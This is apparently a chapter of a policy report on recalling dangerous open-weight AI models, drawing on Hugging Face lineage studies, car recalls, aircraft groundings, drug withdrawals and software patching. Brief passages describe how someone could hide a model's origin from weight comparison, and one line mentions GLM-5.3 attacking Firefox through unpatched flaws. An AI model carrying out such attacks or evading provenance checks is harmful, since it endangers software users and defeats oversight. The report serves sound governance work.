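Removing a model from one site also leaves copies on other sites available. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) describes a security project that scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face in November 2026. (A repository is the page and set of files for one model.) The project found five with hidden malicious content, which people had downloaded 2,428 times. Hugging Face disabled them, but a copy of one was still available on Ollama, another service for downloading models.

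### Who finds it harder to get a copy

Bengio and colleagues argue that even an incomplete removal can deter casual misusers. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, similarly told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals can remove a model's safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering the altered model to everyone on a popular website.

Hosts can discourage casual users without deleting a model. In 2022, a YouTuber uploaded GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from a notoriously hateful forum, to Hugging Face. The company's chief executive first suggested adding warnings and disabling the page's demonstration and one-click deployment, but staff later blocked the model completely. Gorwa and Veale think obstacles short of a full block may prevent some opportunistic misuse, but they consider them a limited response because anyone who can still download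 a model can build it into other software.

The effect of taking down the model in the example would depend on who was likely to misuse it. A bored teenager might give up after one failed search, but a ransomware gang would keep looking, and removal wouldn't affect a gang that already had the file. The case studies record what hosts did but not how many attacks followed, so they cannot show how much harm removal prevents. I expect it to reduce the number of attackers more than the damage, because each skilled group causes more damage.

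### How restrictions disappear from derivatives

A host that wants to remove derivatives, or put a warning on them, first has to identify them. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how quickly information about licence restrictions gets lost. Some developers write restrictions into a model's licence, such as a ban on using it for surveillance or malware, and expect them to apply to derivatives. Fine-tuning copies a model's abilities but not its licence, so the maker of each derivative has to state the restrictions again.

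The researchers collected the public records of 2,142,823 model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025. A program read the labels, descriptions and names and identified 1,033,781 links between a model and another made from it. Another program searched the licences for restrictions on use. The researchers then traced the descendants of the 1,916 models that carried such a restriction and had no parent, following 133,812 descendants for up to ten steps.

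The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved about every 1.31 steps. If the curve starts at 100%, the share left after *h* steps is

share = 0.5^(*h* / 1.31)

If the original model carried a restriction, an estimated 59% of models one step removed from it would still mention that restriction, falling to 20% after three steps and 2.5% after seven. For example, a law firm might fine-tune the model on contracts, someone else might merge that version with another model, and a hobbyist might then compress the result for a laptop. The laptop version is three steps from the original, and only about one in five models at that distance would still mention the restriction.

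The paper's other main result is a "governance horizon" at seven steps, beyond which at least 80% of descendants lack enough public evidence for anyone to decide whether a restriction applies. The half-life measures whether a restriction is still visible, while the 80% figure measures whether an outsider can reach any conclusion, so the two are not points on the same curve.

For example, if a modifier replaces a restrictive licence with a permissive one, which allows nearly any use, the restriction is no longer visible and the model counts as a loss when the half-life is calculated. But because the new licence is clear, an outsider may still be able to judge the model's licensing status, even if only to conclude that the modifier broke the original's terms. Conversely, a derivative may repeat the restriction but have another ancestor with no licence information, so the study treats its status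 as ambiguous.

Xu and colleagues also chose the 80% threshold. The share of models an outsider could judge was 38% after one step, sometimes above half between the second and fourth steps, 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. If the boundary were set where this share first fell below 10%, it would still be at seven steps, but a cutoff of 30% would move it to six and a cutoff of 40% to the first step. Xu and colleagues note that most descendants are only a few steps from the original, so the early losses probably matter more in practice than the boundary at seven.

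These findings apply only to models that had a restriction to begin with, and many popular ones have none. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded open models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all had a descriptive page, but only 21.2% of them referred to a policy on acceptable use. Most had permissive licences, which let people redistribute a model. If the model in the example had a permissive licence, people who re-uploaded it after the takedown would probably not be breaking that licence.

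A revocation notice might spread even less than a licence restriction. The restriction is already on the model's page when someone makes a derivative, so it is easy to copy. The notice arrives months later, when many hobbyists will have moved on, and everyone who has made a derivative would have to hear about it and go back to edit an old page.

### What mandatory declarations would change

Other software has better records of what it depends on. Xu and colleagues compared the models with PyPI, the main public library of packages for the Python programming language, where each package lists the others it needs in a form that software can read. They started with packages under strict licences that require others to share their own code on the same terms, then scored the licences of packages that depended on them from 0 to 1 for strictness. The average score fell from 1 to 0.53 after one step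 of dependency and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 up to the fifth step.

The comparison is loose, because a strictness score differs from a count of visible restrictions, and a package that uses another package isn't a modified copy of it. But it suggests that openness alone doesn't cause records to disappear. One likely reason for the difference is that packages need accurate dependency lists to work, whereas a fine-tuned model works just as well with an empty description.

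The researchers also simulated rules that a platform could adopt for models without clear licence information. One rule would give each such model the strictest terms among its ancestors. Applying it to half of the models barely moved the seven-step boundary, and it helped reliably only when it covered nearly all of them. Many chains contain no ancestor with a clear licence, so the derivatives had no terms to inherit.

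A second rule would require every model to have a definite declaration and would label it restricted if no ancestor supplied one. The boundary moved to an average of 7.3 steps when the platform enforced this rule for a quarter of the models, 8.5 for half and 19.8 for three quarters. The last figure is very uncertain, since the simulations ranged from 8 steps to more than 30. Part of the improvement comes from the default, because a model counts as resolved once the platform has labelled it restricted, even if no ancestor ever had a restriction.

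For revocation, the most useful thing for modifiers to declare would be a model's parents, in a form that software can read. If the certified model were listed as the parent of the legal fine-tune, the legal fine-tune as a parent of the merged model, and the merged model as the parent of the laptop version, the host could automatically put a warning on all of them. Hugging Face already has a field for this, but modifiers can leave it empty.

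A badly handled takedown can break this chain. Xu and colleagues' program discarded any reference to a parent that was not on Hugging Face. If the developer in the example deleted the official page completely, the same program would lose the links from the model's direct derivatives, even if their makers had honestly declared their parent. The host should therefore keep the model's name and hash on record after removing the files, which would also help against the attack Unit 42 described.

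### Finding derivatives that nobody declared

Since hashes cannot identify modified copies, a host has to rely on declared parents, which help only if the modifier reported them honestly. Xu and colleagues wrote a program to recover these declarations. They compared it with GPT-5 on a sample of 417 repositories and estimated that 94% of the parents it named were correct and that it found 94% of those it should have. When GPT-5 found no parent, the program still named one 31% of the time, so automatic warnings based on its results would sometimes flag unrelated models.

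These figures also don't measure success when people hide a model's origin. GPT-5 read the same public descriptions as the program, so neither could identify a parent model that the descriptions left out.

A tester can look for undeclared derivatives by comparing models' weights. Training starts from random numbers, so two separately trained models have very different weights even if they behave alike. Fine-tuning usually changes the parent's weights only slightly, and compression stores them less precisely, so much of the original pattern remains. A strong match between two large models is therefore good evidence that they share an origin.

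The evidence becomes weaker the more someone has changed the model. Extensive further training moves the weights away from the original's, and merging mixes them with another model's. Someone who wants to hide the model's origin can also rearrange the weights without affecting its behaviour, and a simple comparison would then miss the link. Comparing weights fails completely for a distilled model that shares none with its teacher. Testers also need the weights file, which they won't have if a company offers the model only through an API.

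Testers who don't have access to a model's weights can look for a fingerprint in its answers. Before release, a developer can train a model to give a peculiar answer to a secret question, and later put the question to any service that might be using the model. Further training can erase that answer, however. Testers can also check whether two models give similar answers to many ordinary questions. Similar answers could reveal that one model was distilled from the other, but models trained on much of the same data may also resemble each other.

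Even an accurate test would make many mistakes on a site as large as Hugging Face. Suppose the certified model has 500 derivatives among the 3.27 million repositories, and a test finds all of them but wrongly flags one unrelated model in a thousand. It would produce almost 3,300 false matches, and fewer than one in seven flagged models would be real derivatives. A host could use the test to choose models for closer inspection but should not delete every match automatically.

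A confirmed match shows where a model came from, but not what it can do. The law firm's version might still be able to carry out the attack, while heavy compression might have damaged that ability in the laptop version. Certifiers would have to test derivatives to find out. They couldn't test hundreds at once, so they would do well to start with the most downloaded ones.

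## How vehicle recalls and drug withdrawals work

Regulators of cars, aircraft and medicines often have to deal with dangerous products that customers already own. Their methods range from a letter asking the owner to visit a dealer to an order grounding every aircraft of one model. The results suggest how much a recall can achieve when the product is a physical object and somebody knows roughly who has it.

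### From the defect to the repair

In the United States, a vehicle recall begins when the manufacturer or the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, decides that a vehicle has a safety defect or breaks a federal safety standard. Under the process described in NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025), the manufacturer then files a report that identifies the vehicles, summarises the problem and describes the free remedy. Within 60 days it must write to the owners by first-class mail. If the repair isn't ready by then, it sends an interim notice and writes again when the repair is available.

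Most manufacturers find owners by buying registration records that come from state motor vehicle departments. Owners take their cars to a dealer, who does the repair for free. The manufacturer reports its progress to NHTSA every quarter for two years and then once a year for another three.

NHTSA can order a manufacturer to send more notices, but it cannot force owners to have their cars repaired, as its *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) acknowledges. Federal law forbids dealers to sell new cars with unrepaired recalls, but not used ones. Rental companies may not rent out or sell any car with an unrepaired recall.

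NHTSA measures progress with a simple formula:

completion rate = vehicles remedied / (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable)

If a manufacturer recalls 100,000 cars, repairs 63,000 and finds that 10,000 no longer exist, the completion rate is 63,000 out of 90,000, or 70%. A car also counts as remedied if a dealer inspects it and finds that it doesn't need the repair. Manufacturers supply the figures, and NHTSA says it has little means of verifying them.

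### How many owners respond

NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) gives an average completion rate of 73.4% for vehicle recalls that began in 2024. The rate was 67.0% for 2023 and 61.5% for 2021, the lowest in the eleven years covered. A recall enters these averages after five quarters of progress reports, or earlier if it reaches 100%. The 2024 figure may be slightly too high because some slow recalls from late that year were not yet included.

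Newer cars are much more likely than older ones to be repaired after a recall. About 87% of newer cars get their repairs, partly because they still go back to the dealer for servicing and the dealer knows the owner, while older cars have often changed hands. The completion rate also falls from roughly 80% when the manufacturer can offer a repair within 60 days to about 50% when owners have to wait more than a year. Repairs for large recalls tend to take longer to become available. From 2021 to 2025, 79% of recalls had a repair available within two months, but those recalls covered only 53% of the recalled vehicles.

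Many recall letters never reach the owner. One manufacturer found that about 45% of owners with unrepaired cars might not be receiving its notices. Recalls of tyres, child seats and other equipment are less successful than vehicle recalls, which NHTSA attributes mainly to vehicle registration making car owners easier to find. An open-weight model is more like a child seat than a car in this respect, because people can usually get the model without giving their name.

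Unlike some holders of a dangerous model, car owners also have a strong reason to cooperate with a recall, because the defect may kill them. Even so, more than a quarter of recalled vehicles go unrepaired, and in one survey 40% of owners gave inconvenience as their main reason for skipping the repair.

A completion rate could be misleading for models, because the people who want the dangerous ability are the least likely to cooperate. Suppose 73 of every 100 holders delete their copies, a completion rate about as good as for cars, but the other 27 include nearly everyone who intends to use the model for cyberattacks. The recall would then prevent hardly any attacks.

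### The Takata airbags

The largest vehicle recall in US history, of airbags made by the Japanese company Takata, shows what regulators can achieve with years of extra effort. The airbags can explode after long exposure to heat and humidity, firing pieces of metal at people in the car. About 67 million of them are under recall in the United States. NHTSA has confirmed 28 deaths there, and at least 400 people have reportedly been injured.

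There were not enough replacement parts at first, so NHTSA divided the cars into twelve groups by risk and ordered manufacturers to get parts for the most dangerous ones first. Some owners received a new airbag of the same defective design as a stopgap, since the danger grows as the airbag ages. Takata also had to accept an independent monitor, the lawyer John Buretta.

*Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls* (Buretta, 2020) reported a completion rate of 79% for the first ten groups of the recall. Manufacturers had repaired or otherwise accounted for about 50 million airbag inflators, the parts that can explode. The completion rate was unusually high for old cars, whose recalls typically reach around 60% or less.

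Manufacturers raised recall completion rates by doing far more than the law normally requires. Once 60% of the cars in a recall had been repaired, about half of the registration records for the rest were wrong. Manufacturers looked for better addresses in repair-shop records, insurance files and utility bills, and sent people to knock on doors. The sender of the message also mattered. When Virginia's toll authority emailed about 37,000 drivers, they completed the repair at eight to ten times the rate of other outreach. Similarly, someone who has downloaded a model might pay more attention to a message from a host they use every day than to one from a developer they have never dealt with.

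The monitor's team also found that many owners thought the airbag might fail to inflate and did not realize it might explode. Words such as "kill" and "explode" prompted more repairs than "defective" did. AI regulators could not use such vivid warnings as freely, since they would also advertise the model to criminals.

The last few million defective Takata airbags have proved very hard to find and replace. In February 2026, Carrier Management (2026) reported an estimate from the vehicle-history company CARFAX that more than five million cars on US roads still had them. NHTSA's *Consumer Alert* from the same month says that the US arm of Fiat Chrysler had replaced more than 6.6 million inflators and was now telling the owners of its remaining 225,000 unrepaired vehicles not to drive them. Such warnings don't always work. Another NHTSA *Consumer Alert* reports that a Takata airbag killed someone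 in a 2006 Ford Ranger that was already under a "do not drive" warning.

### Making the owner responsible

Some governments require owners to act on recalls. NHTSA reports that Germany withdraws the registration of cars whose owners ignore recalls, and that Britain introduced a fine of £2,500 for driving an unsafe vehicle. California refuses to renew a car's registration if its owner has ignored an emissions recall. A 2015 bill in Congress would have applied a similar rule to safety recalls nationwide, but it didn't pass. One objection is that such rules do the most harm to poorer people, who own more of the older cars and may have no other way to get to work.

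Australia combined a compulsory recall of Takata airbags with sanctions on vehicle registration. Its consumer regulator, the ACCC, announced that manufacturers had completed 99.9% of the recall, which covered just over three million vehicles. NHTSA's report to Congress quotes the 99.9% figure without mentioning that it includes about 312,000 vehicles whose airbags had not been replaced.

The Australian regulator had deemed these vehicles compliant because they were stolen, written off or long unregistered, or because their owners could not be reached or did not reply. If none of them are counted as compliant, about 90% of vehicles had new airbags. The share was about 96% if the stolen, written-off and unregistered vehicles are excluded from the total, as in NHTSA's formula. Both figures are far above the usual American result, though Australia had a smaller fleet and required manufacturers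 to contact owners repeatedly.

These sanctions work because a driver needs a registration to use public roads, and police can check a number plate. A law could ban people from keeping the model in the example, but someone running it at home needs no registration. A regulator could require a business that already needs a licence, such as a hospital or a bank, to stop using the model or lose its licence.

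### Recalls without certificates

In the United States, car manufacturers certify their own vehicles under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act and must recall defective ones. NHTSA does not approve designs before they go on sale, so recalls don't depend on revoking a safety certificate from a regulator.

In the European Union, a national authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it across the bloc. The authority can later withdraw that approval, which stops further sales under it. Dealing with cars already on the road requires separate corrective measures, including recalls. Lawmakers could likewise require AI developers to act when a model is found to be dangerous, certified or not. This would cover the many open-weight models whose developers never apply for a certificate.

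US emissions rules, unlike the safety rules, require a government certificate. EPA's *Volkswagen Clean Air Act Civil Settlement* explains that each certificate covers only vehicles that match the design in the manufacturer's application. Between model years 2009 and 2016, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that reduced emissions during official tests but not in normal driving. Even an unrevoked certificate would not cover a car with such undisclosed software.

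The settlement gave Volkswagen until June 2019 to modify or take off the road at least 85% of the cars with 2.0-litre engines, which were the large majority. It also had to reach 85% in California separately. For every percentage point it fell short, it would pay $85 million nationally and $13.5 million for California into a fund for reducing diesel pollution.

Volkswagen had to offer to buy the cars back at their value just before the scandal became public, or to end leases without charge. Once regulators had approved a modification, owners could choose that instead. The company could resell or export the cars it bought back only after making the approved modification. Volkswagen estimated that reaching the 85% target and compensating customers under two related settlements would cost up to $10.033 billion.

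The approach seems to have worked. According to Green Car Reports (2018), a report by the independent claims supervisor apparently showed that Volkswagen met its target about a year early. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, later reported that Volkswagen and Porsche had repaid car buyers more than $9.5 billion. More than 86% of the people who completed a claim chose to return the car. That figure reflects which remedy claimants preferred and excludes owners who never made a claim.

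In an ordinary recall, a manufacturer can meet many of its obligations by sending letters to owners, even if few respond. Under the Volkswagen settlement, each unrepaired car could cost the company money until it reached the 85% target, which gave it a reason to find out what owners wanted.

An AI developer could face similar payments, perhaps from money it had deposited in advance, but it could not buy back its model, because someone could take the payment for deleting one copy and keep another. If the payment were large enough, people would download more copies just to delete them. A target of 85% also requires a known total, and nobody knows how many copies of the model in the example exist. A regulator could instead set a target for something it can count, such as the share of known inference providers that have stopped offering the model.

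### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation authorities can stop people from using a product they already own. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading led software to push the nose down repeatedly. China and the EU grounded the 737 MAX within days of the second crash, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did the same on March 13.

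The FAA's order prohibited US airlines from flying the 737 MAX anywhere and foreign airlines from flying it in US airspace. Three American airlines were operating 72 of the almost 390 aircraft in service worldwide. The airlines had to park their planes even though they had bought them legally and maintained them properly. The FAA could permit flights without passengers, for example to move an aircraft to storage.

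This power comes from how aviation certificates work. Boeing holds a type certificate for the design, and each aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate before anyone may fly it. To keep that certificate effective, the operator has to maintain the aircraft as the rules require and carry out any repairs the FAA orders in an "airworthiness directive". Each flight made without complying with a directive is a separate violation.

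The FAA did not revoke the type certificate. It lifted the grounding in November 2020 and issued a directive requiring new flight-control software, some wiring changes, a sensor test and a test flight before each aircraft returned to service. Airlines also had to train their pilots. Unlike a car recall, the directive did not depend on persuading owners by letter, because an aircraft could not legally carry passengers until the work was done.

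If an open-weight model's certificate were likewise a condition of lawful use, its revocation would be harder to enforce. An airliner has a registration number painted on its side and needs airports, air traffic control and trained pilots, so authorities would quickly notice an airline that ignored the grounding. They could also fairly easily notice an inference provider that sells access to the model, but they would have more trouble noticing a criminal who runs it on a private server.

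Even a complete grounding in one country would leave other countries free to decide for themselves. Aviation regulators usually recognise each other's certificates and follow each other's warnings, though in this case the American regulator acted after several others. Regulators have no comparable arrangement for AI models.

### How drug recalls work

Medicines are more like model weights in that a manufacturer distributes enormous numbers of identical units and never meets most of the people who use them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts recalls into three classes. Class I covers products with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. Class II covers products whose harm is likely to be temporary or reversible, or that are unlikely to cause serious harm. Class III covers products that are unlikely to harm anyone but break a rule, for example because of a minor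 labelling error.

For most drugs, the FDA cannot order a recall. It asks the company to carry one out, and companies nearly always agree, because the FDA can publicise the danger, ask a court to seize the products and create other problems for a company that refuses. A refusal would also look bad to a jury. Congress has given the FDA power to order recalls of some products, including medical devices and, since 2018, opioids and other controlled drugs.

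A drug recall plan states whether the recall stops at wholesalers, continues to pharmacies, or extends to patients. The company then checks whether its customers received the notice and acted on it. Depending on the danger, FDA guidelines may call for it to contact all of them, 10%, 2% or none. These checks measure how many businesses responded, but usually don't show how many tablets people had already taken or still had at home.

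Prescription packages in the United States carry serial numbers, so businesses can trace them as far as the pharmacy. Pharmacies often know which patients received a drug, but there is no national list that the manufacturer can use to find them all. Even so, drugs are much easier to trace than open weights, whose copies have no serial numbers.

Medicines also expire. Even if a recall misses some packages, patients will use most of them or throw them away within a few years. A model file doesn't expire. People may lose interest in it as newer models appear, but a copy that could carry out a cyberattack in 2026 will still have that ability if someone finds it on an old disk in 2036. Whether the attack works will depend on how much defences have improved.

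### How Makena lost its approval

A recall concerns products already supplied, often a few faulty batches, while withdrawing a drug's approval ends the company's permission to sell it at all. Withdrawal can take a long time when the manufacturer objects, as happened with Makena, an injected hormone meant to prevent premature birth.

The FDA approved Makena in 2011 under a faster procedure that accepts early evidence if the company later confirms that the drug works. In the first trial, which had 463 participants, 36% of the women who received the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those who received a placebo. In the confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women, 11.0% gave birth before 35 weeks with the drug and 11.5% without it, and babies in the drug group were no healthier.

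The results appeared in 2019, and the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing approval in October 2020. Covis, the company that then owned Makena, asked for a hearing, which took place two years later. The outside advisers voted 14 to 1 against leaving the drug on the market. On April 6, 2023, the FDA withdrew approval with immediate effect. Doctors could prescribe the drug throughout the dispute.

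A developer at risk of losing its certificate should also be able to respond to the evidence against its model. But if the certifier waited two and a half years for the response, revocation would come too late to affect most downloads. Under drug law, the health secretary can suspend approval immediately if a drug is an "imminent hazard" and hold the hearing afterwards. Officials used this power in 1977 against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood. For the model in the example, an immediate suspension followed by a quick hearing would make more sense than the procedure used for Makena.

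Withdrawing Makena's approval made further distribution illegal but did not itself bring back doses that clinics already had. The FDA had little reason to recover them, because it had mainly found that Makena didn't work, not that a single injection was likely to kill someone.

### Generic drugs and pharmacy-made copies

The FDA withdrew approval of Makena's generic versions on the same day. A generic is another company's version of an approved drug, with the same active ingredient. Its manufacturer shows that the product is the same in the relevant respects and relies on the evidence that the original is safe and effective, instead of repeating the clinical trials. If the FDA withdraws the original's approval because that evidence no longer holds, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires the agency to withdraw the generics' approvals too.

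Companies also stop selling drugs for commercial reasons, such as low profits. When a company voluntarily stops selling a drug, the FDA decides whether safety or effectiveness was a reason. If it was, generic versions lose their approvals; otherwise, their manufacturers can keep selling them. This prevents a dangerous drug from staying on sale as a generic after the original company quietly drops it.

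A similar rule would help with derivatives of AI models. Suppose the law firm's fine-tuned model had received a certificate partly because the original had passed its tests. If the certifier revoked the original's certificate over the missed ability, the derivative's certificate should end too. If a developer retired a model, the certifier could ask whether the reason was a danger that derivatives might share.

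The comparison is imperfect because two drugs with the same active ingredient will usually share its dangers, while fine-tuning or compression can remove an ability from a model or make it stronger. A certifier could reasonably suspend every certificate that relied on the original's tests, then restore one when its holder showed that the derivative lacked the dangerous ability. This would put the cost of testing on the holder, which seems fairer than expecting the certifier to test every derivative before suspending any certificates.

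Most derivatives will never have been certified. Compounding is a closer precedent for these in drug law. It means preparing a medicine to order, for example without an ingredient the patient is allergic to. Compounded medicines don't need FDA approval, so the FDA has no approval to withdraw. Pharmacies had been compounding the hormone in Makena for years before the FDA approved the branded version.

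Withdrawing a drug can even make it easier for pharmacies to compound. Pharmacies generally may not regularly copy a commercially available medicine, but that restriction ends when the approved product leaves the market. Congress therefore told the FDA to keep a list of drugs withdrawn because they were unsafe or ineffective. Pharmacies may not compound those drugs under the ordinary exemptions, even if they never had any connection to the original manufacturer.

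The entries can be specific enough to let safe uses continue. The painkiller bromfenac left the market after causing liver failure, and the list covers every product containing it except eye drops. For the anti-nausea drug ondansetron, the list covers only intravenous products with a single dose above 16 milligrams.

A list of revoked models could similarly name the original model and the dangerous ability, and apply to any derivative that still had that ability, whatever its hash. Businesses would have to check what their model came from and either test it or stop using it. This is much harder than reading the ingredients on a medicine bottle, especially when whoever modified the model has not declared the original.

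A regulator would also have to update a list like this quickly. The FDA normally adds drugs by issuing a regulation, after consulting advisers and asking for public comments, so a drug can lose its approval long before it is added to the list. During a delay like that, anyone could make thousands of copies of a model. A regulator could add the model provisionally on the day it suspends certification and remove it if the developer wins its hearing.

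### What open weights lack

| | Vehicles | Aircraft | Drugs | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register of units | State registration, often with old addresses | A registration for each aircraft | Serial numbers as far as the pharmacy; no national list of patients | Usually none; some hosts collect contact details |
| Gatekeeper | Dealers, and registration offices where the law allows | Aviation authorities, airlines and airports | Wholesalers, doctors and pharmacies | Hosts and inference providers, but not for private copies |
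| Available remedy | Free repair, replacement or buyback | Required repair before further flights | Return or disposal, and another treatment | Deletion or a corrected version |
| Duty on the holder | Usually none in the US; some countries restrict registration | Nobody may fly an aircraft that breaks the order | Businesses must stop selling unapproved drugs; patients usually have no duty | Usually none |
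| Measured completion | 73.4% for US recalls that began in 2024 | Operators record the work on each aircraft | Share of businesses that responded; no general rate for units | No known total, so no rate |

A law could supply part of the missing register by requiring hosts to record who downloads the most capable certified models and requiring businesses to report which models they run. This would not identify people who gave false names or copied the file from a friend, and it would reduce the privacy of people who had done nothing wrong. Recording would have to begin before release, because a register created after the discovery would miss six months of downloads.

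Lawmakers could also make hosts and inference providers gatekeepers by requiring them to act when a certificate is revoked. They could forbid businesses to use a revoked model, much as the FAA forbids airlines to fly a grounded aircraft. Both measures would work best on companies that operate openly. Lawmakers would have to decide whether banning home use was worth the searches and surveillance needed to enforce it, given that most home users would be harmless.

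The missing remedy is harder to supply, because no law can make a corrected model replace an offline copy of the old one. A holder also cannot prove that no copies remain. A car dealer can remove a defective airbag and send it away. A company can show an inspector that its servers no longer run the model, but an employee may still have the same file on a disk at home.

A regulator could still measure parts of a model recall, such as the share of known hosts that had removed the file and the share of inference providers that had stopped running it. If 19 of 20 providers had stopped, the provider rate would be 95%. Reporting this as 95% of copies would be a mistake, because the remaining provider might have most of the customers and the figure would exclude private copies.

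## How software flaws are disclosed and digital certificates revoked

Software makers also lose control of their products once other people have copies, and they seldom try to get the copies back. When somebody finds a dangerous flaw, the maker publishes a corrected version with a warning and relies on users to install it. The digital certificates that identify websites are a closer parallel to a model's certification. The issuer can revoke one within minutes, but this protects only people whose browsers detect the revocation.

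### From a private report to an update

Security researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker before they tell the public. This practice is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, and *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) traces its conventions back about 30 years.

Whoever finds a flaw sends the software's maker a private report explaining how to reproduce it. Both then keep the flaw secret for an agreed period, called the embargo, while the maker writes and tests a fix. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days, so that a slow company cannot hide a flaw from its customers indefinitely. When many companies use the same faulty code, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can warn them all before the embargo ends.

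The maker then releases the fix with a public advisory, which lists the affected versions and the steps users should take. The advisory gives the flaw's number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, so that security tools from different companies can recognise it. Users still have to install the update. The security team for Drupal, a web-publishing program, can choose when to publish, but it doesn't run the sites that use the software. In *Responsibility follows control*, Drupal's founder, Dries Buytaert, writes that good timing can give site owners a fair chance to protect themselves.

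Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. GLM-5.3's attack on Firefox relied on public fixes that users had not yet installed. Software makers accept this risk because everyone who installs the update is safe from that flaw.

### How many users install the fix

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to keep logs. A flaw in it, now known as Log4Shell, let an attacker take over a server by getting it to log a specially written line of text. An engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported the flaw privately on November 24, 2021, to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j. The details were supposed to stay private until a fix was available, but they appeared online on December 9. Apache released a fix the next day, but it was incomplete, and Apache needed several more releases that month.

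The Log4Shell flaw was front-page news, yet many programmers kept using the old version. Apache's president, David Nalley, told the Senate that more than a month later people were still downloading the unpatched version 10,000 times an hour, or about 30% of downloads, according to ASIS International's *The Aftermath of Log4Shell*. Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* reports that developers downloaded vulnerable versions more than 42 million times in 2025, 13% of all Log4j downloads. In the ten countries with the most developers, the share ranged from 8% to 29%, according to Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk*.

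Sonatype runs the main download site for Java libraries, so it has good data, but it also sells tools for avoiding vulnerable ones. Its figures measure downloads, not programs in use. Automated systems download the same file repeatedly, while a company that saved an old copy years ago doesn't appear.

Sonatype found that about 95% of vulnerable components already had a fixed version when someone downloaded them. Many projects still use the old version because their developers specified that exact version and never revisited the choice, or because another library includes it. Sometimes the new version works differently, and programmers would have to rewrite their code to use it.

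Organisations are slow to fix even the flaws that attackers are already using. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* summarises Verizon's 2026 annual report on data breaches, which covers about 13,000 organisations. These organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. Abbasi (2026) explains in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that the figures draw on more than a billion repair records from the security company Qualys.

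One reason flaws stay unpatched is their number, which CyberScoop reports has grown faster than organisations can patch them. Unlike a car recall, a software update needs no trip to a dealer, but a company first has to find every affected machine and check that the new version won't break anything. A hospital replacing an AI model would have to do the same.

### Where updating is compulsory

The US government requires its own civilian agencies to install some updates. In 2021 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) started a public catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers were known to have exploited, and gave agencies deadlines for fixing them. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding directive issued on June 10, replaced the 2021 rules but kept the catalogue.

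An agency's deadline for patching a flaw now depends on whether the affected machine is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and whether a successful attack gives them partial or total control. Some deadlines are as short as three days, according to *CISA tells govt agencies to patch critical exploited flaws in 3 days* (Toulas, 2026). In some cases agencies must also check whether anyone broke in before the agency installed the update.

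The directive can also affect private companies through their contracts, although it doesn't bind contractors itself. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) explains that agencies must review their contracts to make sure contractors running their systems can comply. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, requires providers to adopt matching rules by December 7. However, SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that the 2021 directive did not punish agencies for missing deadlines.

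In its catalogue entries, CISA has often told agencies to stop using a product if no fix or workaround is available. This is the nearest thing in software to revoking permission to use an existing copy. CISA could give the same instruction about a model, and agencies that knew where they were running it could comply.

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) puts its duties on manufacturers instead of users. From December 11, 2027, anyone selling software or connected devices in the EU will have to provide security updates, generally for at least five years. Where possible, products must install these updates automatically unless the user opts out, which should protect people who never read advisories.

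The reporting duties began earlier, on September 11, 2026. Article 14, reproduced in Prighter's *Reporting obligations of manufacturers*, requires a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product to notify a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. Fines for breaking these rules appear to start only in December 2027, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Cyber Resilience Act reporting starts Sept. 11 on an unfinished platform*.

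The Act does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. Under recital 18, regular releases alone don't make a project commercial. The European Commission's draft guidance of March 2026 took a similar view of optional paid support, according to Sorena, a compliance guide. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that the Commission published its guidance in July.

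The Act also covers "stewards", organisations such as foundations that support open-source software intended for commercial use. Article 24, reproduced in Springlex's *Obligations of open-source software stewards*, requires them to have a documented cybersecurity policy. They must also report exploited flaws to the extent that they take part in development, according to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026). That reporting duty probably starts in December 2027, because Article 24 is not among the provisions that apply early. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* says only that stewards will use the reporting system "once applicable".

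The developer in the running example might not have to report anything under this Act. The Act defines software as computer code, and it is doubtful whether weights published on their own qualify. It also defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit. A criminal who uses the model to break into a browser exploits a weakness in the browser, so the reporting duty would fall on the browser's maker.

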